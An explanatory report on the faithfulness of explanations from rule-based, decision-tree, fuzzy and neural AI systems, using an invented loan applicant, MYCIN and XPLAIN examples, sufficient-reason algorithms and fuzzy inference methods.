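# Faithfulness of explanations from rule-based, argumentation-based, fuzzy and neural AI systems

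## What an explanation of an AI decision should be true to

When a bank's artificial intelligence (AI) system rejects a loan application, the applicant can ask why. An explanation of an AI decision is an answer to that question. Explainable AI is the research field that designs and tests such explanations, for diagnoses and bail decisions as well as loans. Its central difficulty is that an explanation can be clear, convincing and even useful for predicting the system's next decision without describing how the system reached the decision being explained.

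In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a mobile operator's refusal to give a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, entitles people who face such automated decisions to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The Court added that a mathematical formula alone does not meet this standard, but information on how far different data would have changed the result may.

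The example throughout is an invented loan applicant who earns 30 thousand a year, has debts equal to 45% of her income, and has held her current job for 3 years. The bank refuses her application. The small systems that assess her below are also invented. Any kind of system can take the same three numbers as input, so the explanations can be compared.

### Four kinds of system

A rule-based system consists of if-then statements and a program that applies them to the facts of a case. If one rule is "if debts exceed 40% of income, refuse", an applicant whose debts are 45% of income would be refused. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) date work on explaining such systems back more than four decades, to expert systems that displayed the rules behind each conclusion. This display is called a trace, and its known weakness is that it leaves out the system's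 general goals and problem-solving strategy.

Fuzzy systems also use if-then rules, but their conditions can be partly met. A fuzzy rule might read "if debts are high, risk is high", and debts at 45% of income might count as high to the degree 0.7, rather than simply being over a 40% cutoff. A rule's firing strength is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a case satisfies its conditions. Several rules usually fire at once, and the system combines their conclusions. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, count fuzzy rule-based systems among the "white-box" models, whose components already have a meaning people can read.

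An argumentation-based system uses an argumentation framework, which is a graph of arguments joined by attacks and supports, and a fixed method for working out which arguments to accept or how strong each one is. For example, "her debts are heavy" might support refusal, and "she has had steady work for 3 years" might attack the step from heavy debts to refusal. The outcome depends on the method as well as the arguments. Čyras and colleagues classify argumentation, like rule-based reasoning, as machine reasoning, and they warn that modern machine reasoning systems can hardly count as explainable merely because they work with symbols.

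A neural network multiplies the applicant's numbers by weights learned from past cases and passes the results through many layers to produce a final number, such as a probability of default. It has no rules or arguments to display. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, contrast this with a decision tree, where a reader can find the reason for a decision by following the inference. A network's learned internal representations are hard to analyse, and networks with millions of parameters were already common when they wrote. Large language models are neural networks too, with the complication that they can write reasons for their own answers.

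### Four questions about one explanation

Suppose the applicant receives a letter that gives her debts as the reason for the refusal. We can ask four questions about this explanation, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the system's output. If it attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts, for example, those debts must in fact have produced the refusal. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as accuracy about the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. The explanation in the Austrian telephone case appears to have been badly unfaithful. The credit agency told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and the information she received pointed to very good credit standing. The Austrian court that referred the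 case saw clear indications that this was contrary to the facts, since the assessment behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford 10 euros a month.

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system reached its decision, even if the system had its facts wrong. If a clerk had typed the applicant's income as 3 thousand instead of 30 thousand, a faithful explanation would give very low income as the reason. The explanation would be good even though the reason was absurd, because it would show the applicant what to contest. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist that an evaluation of faithfulness should treat a model's wrong predictions just like its right ones.

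Fidelity is about agreement of outputs. It is the share of cases in which an explanation, used as a predictor, gives the same output as the system it explains. The measure suits a surrogate, which is a simple readable model that engineers train to imitate a system nobody can read directly. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write $B$ for the system, $E$ for the surrogate and $p(x)$ for the distribution of cases, and define

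$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - L(E,B), \qquad L(E,B) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big].$$

In the simplest version, the loss $\ell$ is 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they agree, so a surrogate that disagrees with the system on 3 applicants in 100 has a fidelity of 97%. Fidelity doesn't measure how accurate the system is, and a surrogate with high fidelity can still predict less accurately than the system. In the experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), simple linear surrogates closely approximated a network's outputs but predicted the real data worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

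Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. A bank could train a text generator on its loan officers' old letters, and the program would write fluent, sensible reasons for any refusal, but those reasons might have played no part in the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg use a similar text generator as an example. They also describe a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the explanations that highlight punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't show what the model used, so better decisions are weak evidence of faithfulness.

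The applicant may read a faithful letter and still not understand the system. In an experiment with 200 participants, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that even fully correct explanations enabled only some people to predict a simulated AI's decisions well above chance.

Published work uses the terms faithfulness and fidelity inconsistently. Baer and colleagues treat correctness, faithfulness and fidelity as the same property. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms a model used, which this report calls faithfulness. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) defines fidelity as closeness to the model's predictions, then lists a measure called "faithfulness correlation" under it. Ras and colleagues define fidelity by inputs and outputs, then write that "in terms of fidelity, local explanations are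 more faithful than global explanations." The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reports that authors often use the two words interchangeably, along with "truthfulness". From here on, faithfulness means agreement with what produced the output, and fidelity means agreement between outputs, whichever word a cited author used.

An agreed definition of faithfulness does not determine how to test for it. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the general requirement leaves choices open, such as which comparisons between explanation and model should count, so existing criteria can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

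### Every output right, for the wrong reason

Suppose another bank's system refuses everyone who earns less than 35 thousand and uses no other input. Suppose also that in some of the applicants' postcodes everyone earns less than 35 thousand, and in the rest everyone earns more. A surrogate that does not use income and refuses by postcode will match the system on every applicant. Its fidelity is 100%, but it gives a false explanation of why the applicant with 30 thousand a year got no loan.

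Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with a simple example in which two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always take the same value. The system outputs 1 when $x_2 \geq 0$ and the surrogate outputs 1 when $x_1 \geq 0$, so the disagreement between them is exactly zero even though they use different inputs. Fidelity misses this difference because it averages over $p(x)$, the distribution of cases that actually occur. A low earner in a rich postcode, for whom the two rules would differ, has probability zero and so does not affect the average. Inputs in real data are rarely perfectly correlated, but strong correlations are common, and the stronger they are, the less fidelity shows about which input the system uses.

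This undermines a common justification for relying on fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The postcode surrogate is a counterexample to half of this assumption, because it makes the same predictions as the system but reasons differently. The other half still holds, that models which reason in the same way make the same predictions, so a lack of fidelity can still show that an explanation is unfaithful. For example, a surrogate that gives the applicant a loan when the system refuses her cannot be a faithful account of that refusal.

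The gap has already caused a public dispute. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of its outputs, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that COMPAS may well be nonlinear and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS could still depend on race, but a model that imitates its outputs could not settle the question.

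When inputs are correlated, an explanation can leave out one that the model uses, as well as include one that it doesn't. Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32 thousand American defendants to build a bail model that relied on race and gender, then made several surrogates for it with fidelities between 97.3% and 98.9%. They showed each of 41 law students either the model itself or one surrogate, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% trusted it. Trust was 88% among those who saw a surrogate that left out race and gender but included previous jail terms and missed court dates, and 10% among those who saw a surrogate that included all four. With about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is very wide. The surrogates differed in plausibility but hardly at all in fidelity.

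Work on language models now makes the same separation. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures whether two models give similar predictions and, separately, whether removing the same piece of input affects both alike. When one model stands in for another, the paper treats it as a critical failure if their predictions agree but removing the same input affects them differently.

### One decision or the whole system, read off or made afterwards

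A local explanation gives the reasons for one specific decision, while a global explanation describes the patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a rejected loan application as an example of the local kind, where the applicant wants to know why she was refused. A regulator looking for discrimination needs a global explanation, because one refusal cannot show how the bank treats other applicants.

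Explanations also differ in where they come from. The trace of a rule-based system comes directly from its own working. A post-hoc explanation, such as a surrogate or most attributions, is produced afterwards by a separate method. An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one output, for instance 0.6 towards refusal for the applicant's debts and 0.1 against it for her 3 years in the job. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a smallest set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Under the rule "if debts exceed 40% of income, refuse", with no exceptions, her debts at 45% of income are a sufficient reason on their own, because the refusal would stand whatever her income and time in the job.

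Rudin holds that post-hoc explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original completely would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. This argument is strong against explanations that copy a whole system, but weaker against a local explanation, which can omit nearly everything and still state nothing false. The sufficient reason above, for example, is short and exactly true of the applicant's refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg share some of Rudin's pessimism and expect that nobody will find a strictly faithful interpretation of a complex model. They propose judging faithfulness by degree instead, so that a method might count as faithful enough for some models or some region of cases.

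Rudin holds that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation, and that this explanation is faithful to what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree, replying that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has checked it. Their example is attention, the weights that set how much a language network focuses on each word of a text. Researchers took attention for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. How much checking an explanation needs depends on how much of the system's working it shows. A complete list of rules, together with the procedure for applying them, leaves little room for error. An extract or a simplified paraphrase needs the same checks as a post-hoc explanation.

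### Asking a person to predict

Researchers can test whether someone understands a system by setting them a task. In forward simulation, the person predicts what the system will output for a new case. The correct answer is the system's output, right or wrong, so a participant who thinks an applicant deserves a loan should still answer "refusal" if they expect the system to refuse it. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim define it, the person sees a case and its output and works out which input to change so that the output changes. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) uses a variant in which the experimenter changes the input and the participant predicts the new output.

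Counterfactual simulation is close to what the refused applicant needs, and to the information on varied data that the Court of Justice was prepared to accept. It can also expose an error that forward simulation misses. Someone using the postcode surrogate to predict decisions about the bank's ordinary applicants will be right every time. But if asked how the woman with an income of 30 thousand a year could get her loan, the same person would answer that she could move to a richer district. The system would still refuse her after the move, because her income would not have changed.

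## Explaining a rule-based system by its own rules

A rule-based system can explain a decision by showing the rules it applied, if its designers made it keep a record of them. Clancey (2019) recalls that 1970s projects treated explanation as an obvious design requirement. One was MYCIN, which advised physicians on infectious diseases. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN recorded its reasoning and used the record to answer questions.

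### Up the chain of goals, and down it

MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism infecting a patient. It looks up the rules that could settle the goal and checks their conditions. If it has not yet determined whether a condition holds, that becomes a new goal, which it pursues by trying more rules or asking the physician. As it runs, it builds a history tree. Each node records a goal, the question or rules used to pursue it, and whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. A goal that comes from a rule's condition is placed below the goal the rule was meant to settle.

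A loan system built this way might have two rules. Rule A refuses a loan if the applicant has a heavy debt burden and an income under 35 thousand. Rule B classes a debt burden as heavy if debts exceed 40% of income. The system starts with the decision and tries rule A. Rule A depends on the debt burden, so the system tries rule B next. Rule B depends on the applicant's debts, so the system prompts the loan officer to enter them.

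If the officer types WHY instead of answering, the system goes one step up the tree and shows that rule B uses the debts to determine whether the burden is heavy. A second WHY goes up another step, to rule A and the decision on the loan. HOW goes down the tree and shows that rule A produced the refusal, rule B classified the burden as heavy, and the officer entered the figure of 45% of income for the debts.

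MYCIN explained its reasoning with real medical rules. In a sample consultation, it asks whether an infection was acquired in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that it is trying to find the organism's category. It lists three conditions of Rule 37 that it has already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow. The physician then asks HOW it obtained the result of a laboratory stain. MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

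The same record can also show why something did not happen. To explain why it ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN finds every rule that could have concluded streptococcus and looks up why each one did not apply. In the example, the only such rule was Rule 33, which required a round organism, and this one was rod-shaped. A loan system could likewise answer "why didn't you approve me?" by listing the approving rules and the condition that failed in each. That would help the applicant more than the refusal rule alone, because she would learn what to change.

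A trace of this kind is faithful to the execution because the decision and the explanation come from the same rule. All of MYCIN's rules are built from a library of 60 components, each with a template that turns it into English, so nobody had to write a separate description that might stop matching the code. If the bank changed the limit in rule B from 40% to 50%, the decisions and the explanations would change together.

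The guarantee is weaker for statements about why MYCIN tried a rule. The programmers wrote their own knowledge of the interpreter, the part of the program that chooses what to do next, into the explanation routines. The routines do not read the interpreter's code. If someone changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN would still print the correct rules but could give a false account of why it tried them.

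### Reasons that never entered the program

Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (edited from a 1983 article), describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule tells the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under 8. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained neither fact. A student who asked about the advice could get the rule but not the reason for it. Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar rule, which combines two drugs without mentioning that they work better together against certain serious infections.

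Leaving out the fact about teeth does not make the trace unfaithful, because MYCIN never used it. An explanation that included it would describe the thinking behind the rule instead of the program's reasoning. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

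People still need the justification to know when to break the rule. A physician who knows that tetracycline harms the teeth may still prescribe it to a child whose infection could be fatal. A loan officer can't tell from rule B why the limit is 40% or when an exception would make sense.

Clancey also found that the order of conditions within a rule reflected a strategy that the rule did not state. One rule links alcoholism to certain bacteria. It checks, in order, that the infection is meningitis, that only circumstantial evidence is available, that the meningitis is bacterial, that the patient is over 17, and that the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and the first three conditions set the context and control which goals the program pursues first. The trace prints all five in the same form, so a reader cannot tell which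 are evidence for the diagnosis and which only direct the consultation.

The order of the rules, by contrast, has no medical meaning. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. It checks for alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. This explanation is faithful to the program, but it teaches a student nothing about diagnosis.

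Even accurately reported numbers in a trace can mislead. MYCIN attaches a certainty factor to each conclusion and prints 0.8, for example, as "strongly suggestive evidence". According to Clancey, the factors in its causal rules generally mix probability with judgments of cost and benefit, including how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A physician who takes the phrase to be about evidence alone will therefore misunderstand the number.

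Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a new system that states general strategies separately from the medical facts they apply to. Converting the rules took many hours of consulting the people who wrote them, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for. A bank that wants to justify its rules later should therefore record the reasons for each rule when it writes the rule.

### Keeping the reasons while the program is written

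Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares an expert system to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers needed this kind of knowledge to write the program, but the program runs correctly without it, so it does not appear in the code.

In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try out a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. They asked questions aloud and he answered them himself. Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated its target dose. A trace of the program's steps can answer only this kind of question. Other questions were about justification. When one participant asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A third kind came from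 confusion over the program's wording, such as whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was abnormal but not changing. Swartout did no formal analysis, so the trial shows that these questions arise but not how often.

Swartout's XPLAIN also handles requests for justification, by having one program write another. The program that does the writing, called the automatic programmer, draws on a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contains facts, such as that both digitalis and low potassium make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over setting its pace. The domain principles contain methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. Starting from an abstract goal, the automatic programmer applies the methods to the facts until it has working code, and it saves every step. If a physician asks why the code reduces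 the dose when potassium is low, XPLAIN can look up the step that produced that instruction and cite the fact about potassium and the heart.

This justification is faithful to how the program was written, because the fact about potassium did produce the instruction, whereas a rationale that an expert supplies years later depends on the expert's memory. But the facts in the domain model could be wrong, and the method only works for programs built this way, so Swartout had to re-implement major portions of the digitalis program to use it. XPLAIN also did not settle the matter for the field, since Čyras and colleagues cite arguments that AI systems are still poor at justifying their inferences.

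### Rebuilding the argument for the reader

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argue that traces are far more useful to the engineers who maintain a system than to the people who use it. They propose reconstructive explanation, in which a separate problem-solving process builds an argument for the system's conclusion. This process can reorganise the original reasoning and add knowledge that the system never used. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, followed them with a tool that explains manufacturing plans without relying on the planner's trace.

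When a physician asked MYCIN how it had used one property of an organism, it listed three rules that used the property, five that failed because of it, and nine more that would have used it but failed for other reasons. The list was accurate, but very little of it would help someone decide whether to trust the diagnosis. Human experts don't explain themselves this way. Clancey observed that physicians often reach a diagnosis through loose associations, then use a causal argument to check that everything fits.

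A reconstructed explanation can give a good argument for a conclusion that the system reached badly. Suppose someone mistypes the limit in rule B as 4% instead of 40%. The applicant's debts are 45% of her income, so the system would refuse her with either limit. The reconstructed explanation could sensibly be that debts of 45% are a heavy burden on an income of 30 thousand. Neither she nor the bank would have reason to question it, and the system would go on refusing people with debts of 10%. A trace would print the 4%, and anyone reading it would see the mistake. Clancey says that MYCIN's developers used its explanations every day to refine their models, and reconstructed ones would have been much less useful for that.

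A reconstructed explanation therefore shows whether the decision can be defended rather than how the system reached it. This can help a physician decide whether to act on advice. It is not enough for the applicant, who under the Court of Justice's ruling is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The bank could also offer her a reconstructed argument, as long as it said clearly that the system had not reached its decision that way.

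Traces can also be made clearer without becoming less faithful. Much of what makes them hard to read is irrelevant to the outcome and can be identified exactly using logic. This is especially useful for rules learned from data.

### Rule 7 and the six rules before it

A learning algorithm can produce rules from records of past loans. Nobody wrote these rules, so there is no expert to ask why a condition is there. The rules often form an ordered list, and the system applies the first rule whose condition holds and ignores the rest.

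Suppose rule 7 of such a list says "if debts exceed 40% of income, refuse", and this is the rule that refuses our applicant. Telling her about rule 7 would be accurate but misleading, because it suggests that debts above 40% always lead to refusal. In fact rule 7 only decides cases that none of the first six rules has decided. If $C_k$ is the condition written in rule $k$, the condition under which rule 7 makes the decision is

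$$\neg C_1 \wedge \neg C_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge \neg C_6 \wedge C_7.$$

If rule 2 approves anyone who earns at least 35 thousand, her neighbour with the same debts and an income of 40 thousand may well get a loan.

Listing all six failed rules would correct the false impression, but it would usually include unnecessary detail. Suppose the other five all lead to refusal. Their failure made no difference, because she would have got the same answer if one of them had applied. She needs to know only that her debts are over 40% and her income is under 35 thousand.

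### A condition on the path that made no difference

A decision tree applies one test at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a decision. The usual explanation is the path, the list of conditions the case met on the way to the decision.

Suppose the bank uses a tree that first tests whether the applicant has been in her job for at least 5 years. It then checks her debts and, where it still matters, her income. Its decisions are as follows.

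| Time in job | Debts over 40% of income | Debts of 40% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years or more | Refuse if income is under 35 thousand, otherwise approve | Approve |
| Under 5 years | Refuse if income is under 35 thousand, otherwise approve | Refuse if income is under 20 thousand, otherwise approve |

The applicant's path has three conditions: under 5 years in the job, debts over 40%, and income under 35 thousand. The system checked all three, so the path faithfully records its steps. But her time in the job had no effect on the result, because with debts over 40%, both rows of the table give the same decision. If the bank sent her the whole path, she might wait two years to reach 5 years in the job, apply again with the same debts and income, and be refused again.

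A sufficient reason fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, so it leaves out conditions like this one. Write $v$ for the applicant's values, $x$ for any possible applicant, and $\kappa(x)$ for the system's decision on $x$. A set $S$ of inputs is sufficient for the decision on $v$ if

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

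A sufficient reason is "smallest" only in the sense that removing any one of its inputs makes it insufficient, so the same decision may have another sufficient reason with fewer inputs.

### Finding a sufficient reason by deletion

The deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason by trying to do without each input in turn.

1. Start with all the inputs on the path. Together they are sufficient, because anyone with the same values on them follows the same path.
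2. Choose one input and let it take any value, while the other inputs still in the set keep their values.
3. Look for a leaf of the tree, meaning an end point with a decision, that gives a different decision and that some applicant could now reach. If there is none, delete the input from the set. If there is one, put the input back.
4. Do the same for each remaining input, leaving the deleted ones free to vary.

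The algorithm needs to check each input only once. Freeing more inputs can only make more leaves reachable, so an input that it had to keep cannot become unnecessary later. A path with $k$ inputs therefore needs $k$ checks, and each check takes at most one pass through the tree, so the method is fast. The same check is far harder for a neural network, which has no short list of leaves to inspect.

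The algorithm first tests our applicant's time in the job. With debts at 45% and income at 30 thousand, the tree refuses her however long she has worked there, so the algorithm deletes that input. It then varies her debts while holding income at 30 thousand. The tree would approve her if her debts were 30%, so the algorithm keeps debts. Finally, it varies her income while holding debts at 45%. The tree would approve her if her income were 40 thousand, so the algorithm keeps income too. Her sufficient reason consists of her debts and her income.

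The tree compares these values only with fixed limits, so the explanation covers other applicants too. The tree refuses everyone with debts over 40% and income under 35 thousand. In *The Shape of Explanations*, Mullins (2023) defines a rule-based explanation as a region of possible cases that contains the case in question and in which the classification never changes, and he calls the region's size its coverage. If we know how applicants are distributed, we can measure coverage as the share of applicants who fall inside the region. Deleting the condition on time in the job widens the region to include long-serving employees, and the tree still refuses everyone in it.

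The words "whatever the other inputs are" matter when inputs are correlated, as with the bank that refused people by income and the surrogate that used postcodes instead. Fixing the postcode and varying income would include a high earner from a poor district, whom the bank would approve, so the postcode is not sufficient for refusal. The disadvantage is that the algorithm also considers people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and an explanation may keep a condition only because of such a case.

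### Why redesigning the tree does not solve the problem

Reordering the bank's tree to check debts first would remove the irrelevant first condition from our applicant's path, but it would add an unnecessary condition to another applicant's path.

The bank refuses applicants who earn 15 thousand if their debts are over 40% or they have been in the job for under 5 years. Any decision tree for this policy must test one of these two conditions before the other, so it puts an unnecessary condition on some applicants' paths to refusal. If it tests debts first, the path for a new employee with low debts includes "debts of 40% or less", although the bank would refuse them whatever their debts. If it tests time in the job first, the path for a long-serving employee with high debts includes "5 years or more in the job", which is also unnecessary.

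The number of unnecessary conditions can grow without limit. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who shows at least one of ten warning signs. To approve an applicant, a tree has to check that all ten are absent. If an applicant shows only the sign that the tree checks last, the path to refusal has ten conditions. Nine of them are that a sign is absent, but the sufficient reason is only that the last sign is present.

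Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that only a very restricted class of functions has decision trees with no redundant conditions in their paths. They also found redundancy throughout the trees they examined, which included previously published trees and trees built by several learning algorithms. Their results count against the common assumption that a tree's path is automatically a concise explanation.

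A decision can have more than one sufficient reason, and the order of deletion determines which one the algorithm finds. Take an applicant who, like ours, has debts of 45% and 3 years in the job, but whose income is 15 thousand. If the algorithm tries to delete time in the job first, it ends with debts and income. If it tries debts first, it ends with income and time in the job. Both answers are correct, but an applicant told only about the debts and income might pay off the debts and apply again, and the tree would still refuse because of the low income and the short time in the job. The bank should therefore give such an applicant both reasons, or say directly which changes would lead to approval.

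## Explaining a fuzzy system in words such as "high" and "low"

The rules so far had sharp limits, so debts of 41% of income counted as a heavy burden and debts of 39% did not. A fuzzy system makes this change gradual and uses words such as "high" and "low" in its rules. Bouchon-Meunier, Laurent and Lesot (2022), in *XAI*, argue that fuzzy logic has much to offer explainable AI because it is closer than many other frameworks to human reasoning and intuition. But the words leave out the curves that define them and the arithmetic that combines several rules into one decision, and an explanation can get either wrong.

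### From numbers to degrees

A membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which a number fits a word. Suppose the bank's function for "debt is high" is 0 for debts up to 30% of income, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 from 50% upwards. For debts of $d$ percent between those two points,

$$\mu_{\text{high}}(d) = \frac{d-30}{50-30}.$$

Our applicant's debts are 45% of her income, so they are high to the degree 0.75. "Debt is low" is the complement, so it fits her to the degree 0.25. The degree of "income is low" falls from 1 at 25 thousand to 0 at 45 thousand, which gives 0.75 for her 30 thousand. The degree of "job is long" rises from 0 at 1 year to 1 at 5 years, which gives 0.5 for her 3 years. Each degree describes how well a word fits, such as "high" for her debts. The degrees are not probabilities, because the bank knows exactly what her debts are.

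The bank has three rules:

- **Refusal rule:** if debt is high and income is low, refuse.
- **Long-job rule:** if job is long, approve.
- **Low-debt rule:** if debt is low, approve.

The system usually calculates the firing strength of a rule with several conditions by multiplying their degrees or taking the smallest. With multiplication, the refusal rule fires at 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. The long-job rule fires at 0.5 and the low-debt rule at 0.25. Her debts count both for and against her because 45% is partly high and partly low.

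### From three rules to one decision

Some systems use only the strongest rule, which is called winner-takes-all inference. Here the strongest rule is the refusal rule, so the applicant gets no loan.

In a Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) system, each rule's conclusion is a number or a formula, and the system averages the conclusions, weighted by firing strength. If refusal is 0 and approval is 1, the result is

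$$\frac{0.5625 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1}{0.5625 + 0.5 + 0.25} \approx 0.57.$$

A bank that approves everyone above 0.5 would give her the loan.

In a Mamdani system, the rules' conclusions are also expressed in words, such as "the approval score is low" for refusal and "the approval score is high" for approval. Each word has a curve over the possible scores. The system cuts off each rule's curve at the rule's firing strength, overlays the shapes, and takes the centre of gravity of the combined shape as the score. Suppose "low" falls in a straight line from 1 at a score of 0 to 0 at a score of 1, and "high" is 1 minus "low". The applicant's score is 0.49, just short of approval. The low-debt rule does not affect this score, because the long-job rule has the same conclusion and fires more strongly, so its shape completely covers that of the low-debt rule.

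| How the system combines the rules | Result for the applicant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | The refusal rule wins at 0.5625 | Refuse |
| Weighted average | 0.57 | Approve |
| Weighted average, with the smallest degree for "and" | 0.50 | Exact tie |
| Mamdani, with the centre of gravity | 0.49 | Refuse |

Every row uses the same rules with the same wording, so a list of the rules cannot explain the decision unless it also gives the method for combining them.

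### Quoting only the strongest rule

Suppose the bank uses the weighted average and approves the loan, and its software explains each decision by printing the strongest rule. The applicant would read that her debt is high and her income is low, which is a reason to refuse her. Under winner-takes-all inference, the same sentence would faithfully explain a refusal.

The low-debt rule is the weakest of the three, but without it the average falls to 0.47 and the bank refuses her. A faithful explanation of the average would give each rule's share of the total firing strength: 43% for refusal because of high debt and low income, 38% for approval because of the long job, and 19% for approval because of low debt. This explanation is only one sentence longer than one that gives just the strongest rule.

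Some published methods quote only the strongest rule. *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees* (Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) explains how a fuzzy system classifies beers. In its example, two rules fire at 0.6 and 0.4, and the explanation uses the stronger one. This is right for that system, because the strongest rule determines the class. *Counterfactual rule generation for fuzzy rule-based classification systems* (Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi) also uses only the strongest rule, to keep explanations concise, although it notes that several rules usually fire in a Mamdani system. As the loan example shows, whether quoting only the strongest rule is safe depends on how the system combines its rules.

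Developers can look for the problem by checking how often the quoted rule's conclusion differs from the system's output. The systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes Fingrams, maps that show which rules across the whole system fire together. They help designers find redundant or inconsistent rules.

### Faithful by construction?

Rizzo and colleagues write that there are "no doubts about the faithfulness" of interpreting a fuzzy model's predictions, provided its inputs are normalised (put on a common scale). They regard the rules and fuzzy sets as self-explanatory and say only the function that calculates the output needs interpreting.

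This is true of a complete record of the calculation. With the curves, the three rules and the averaging formula, the applicant could work out the 0.57 herself. The claim does not apply to a sentence such as "approved because job is long", which drops most of that record. It also does not apply to fuzzy rules that engineers extract from a neural network, because those rules are a surrogate and the network still makes the decisions.

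Researchers in fuzzy logic have also questioned how readable fuzzy systems are. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2025) cites Mendel and Bonissone's *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems* (2021) for the view that the readability of fuzzy labels is debatable, especially when there are many labels or users do not know the vocabulary well. *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) objects that fuzzy scholars take for granted that rules are easier to understand than formulas. It adds that a system learned from data is not automatically as readable as one written by experts.

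These objections are mostly about whether people understand the words, while Rizzo and colleagues discuss whether the words match the calculation. Both sides can be right about the same system. If the applicant reads "debt is high" and thinks of debts above 80% of her income, the explanation has used the bank's term accurately, but she has still learned something false. The bank can prevent this by describing the curve along with the word, as in "debts start to count as high at 30% of your income, and count fully from 50%".

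Software that selects the words can also select the wrong one. Stepin and colleagues also use their fuzzy system's vocabulary to explain an ordinary decision tree. One beer has a colour value of 28, which is brown on the experts' scale, where black starts at 29. The tree tests only whether the value is at least 25. The software selects "black" because that word's range best overlaps all values from 25 up, and its explanation is that the beer is a Belgian strong ale because its colour is black. The word describes the tree's condition fairly well but gives the wrong colour for the beer.

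### What training does to the words

When a learning algorithm adjusts the curves, it can change the meaning of a rule without changing its text. According to *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, training tunes fuzzy sets towards accurate predictions rather than meaningful words, and the sets depend heavily on the data sample and its outliers. Suppose training moves the curve for "debt is high" so that it rises between 10% and 30% instead of between 30% and 50%. The applicant's debts now count as fully high and not at all low. The weighted average drops from 0.57 to 0.40 and the bank refuses her, but the wording of all three rules is the same. To see the change, someone would have to compare the curves before and after training.

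Training can also push two sets together until, say, "medium" and "high" cover almost the same debts. Engineers can detect this with the Jaccard ratio, which Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi use to compare rules. The ratio is the area two curves share divided by the total area they cover together. A ratio near 1 means that the two words describe nearly the same set.

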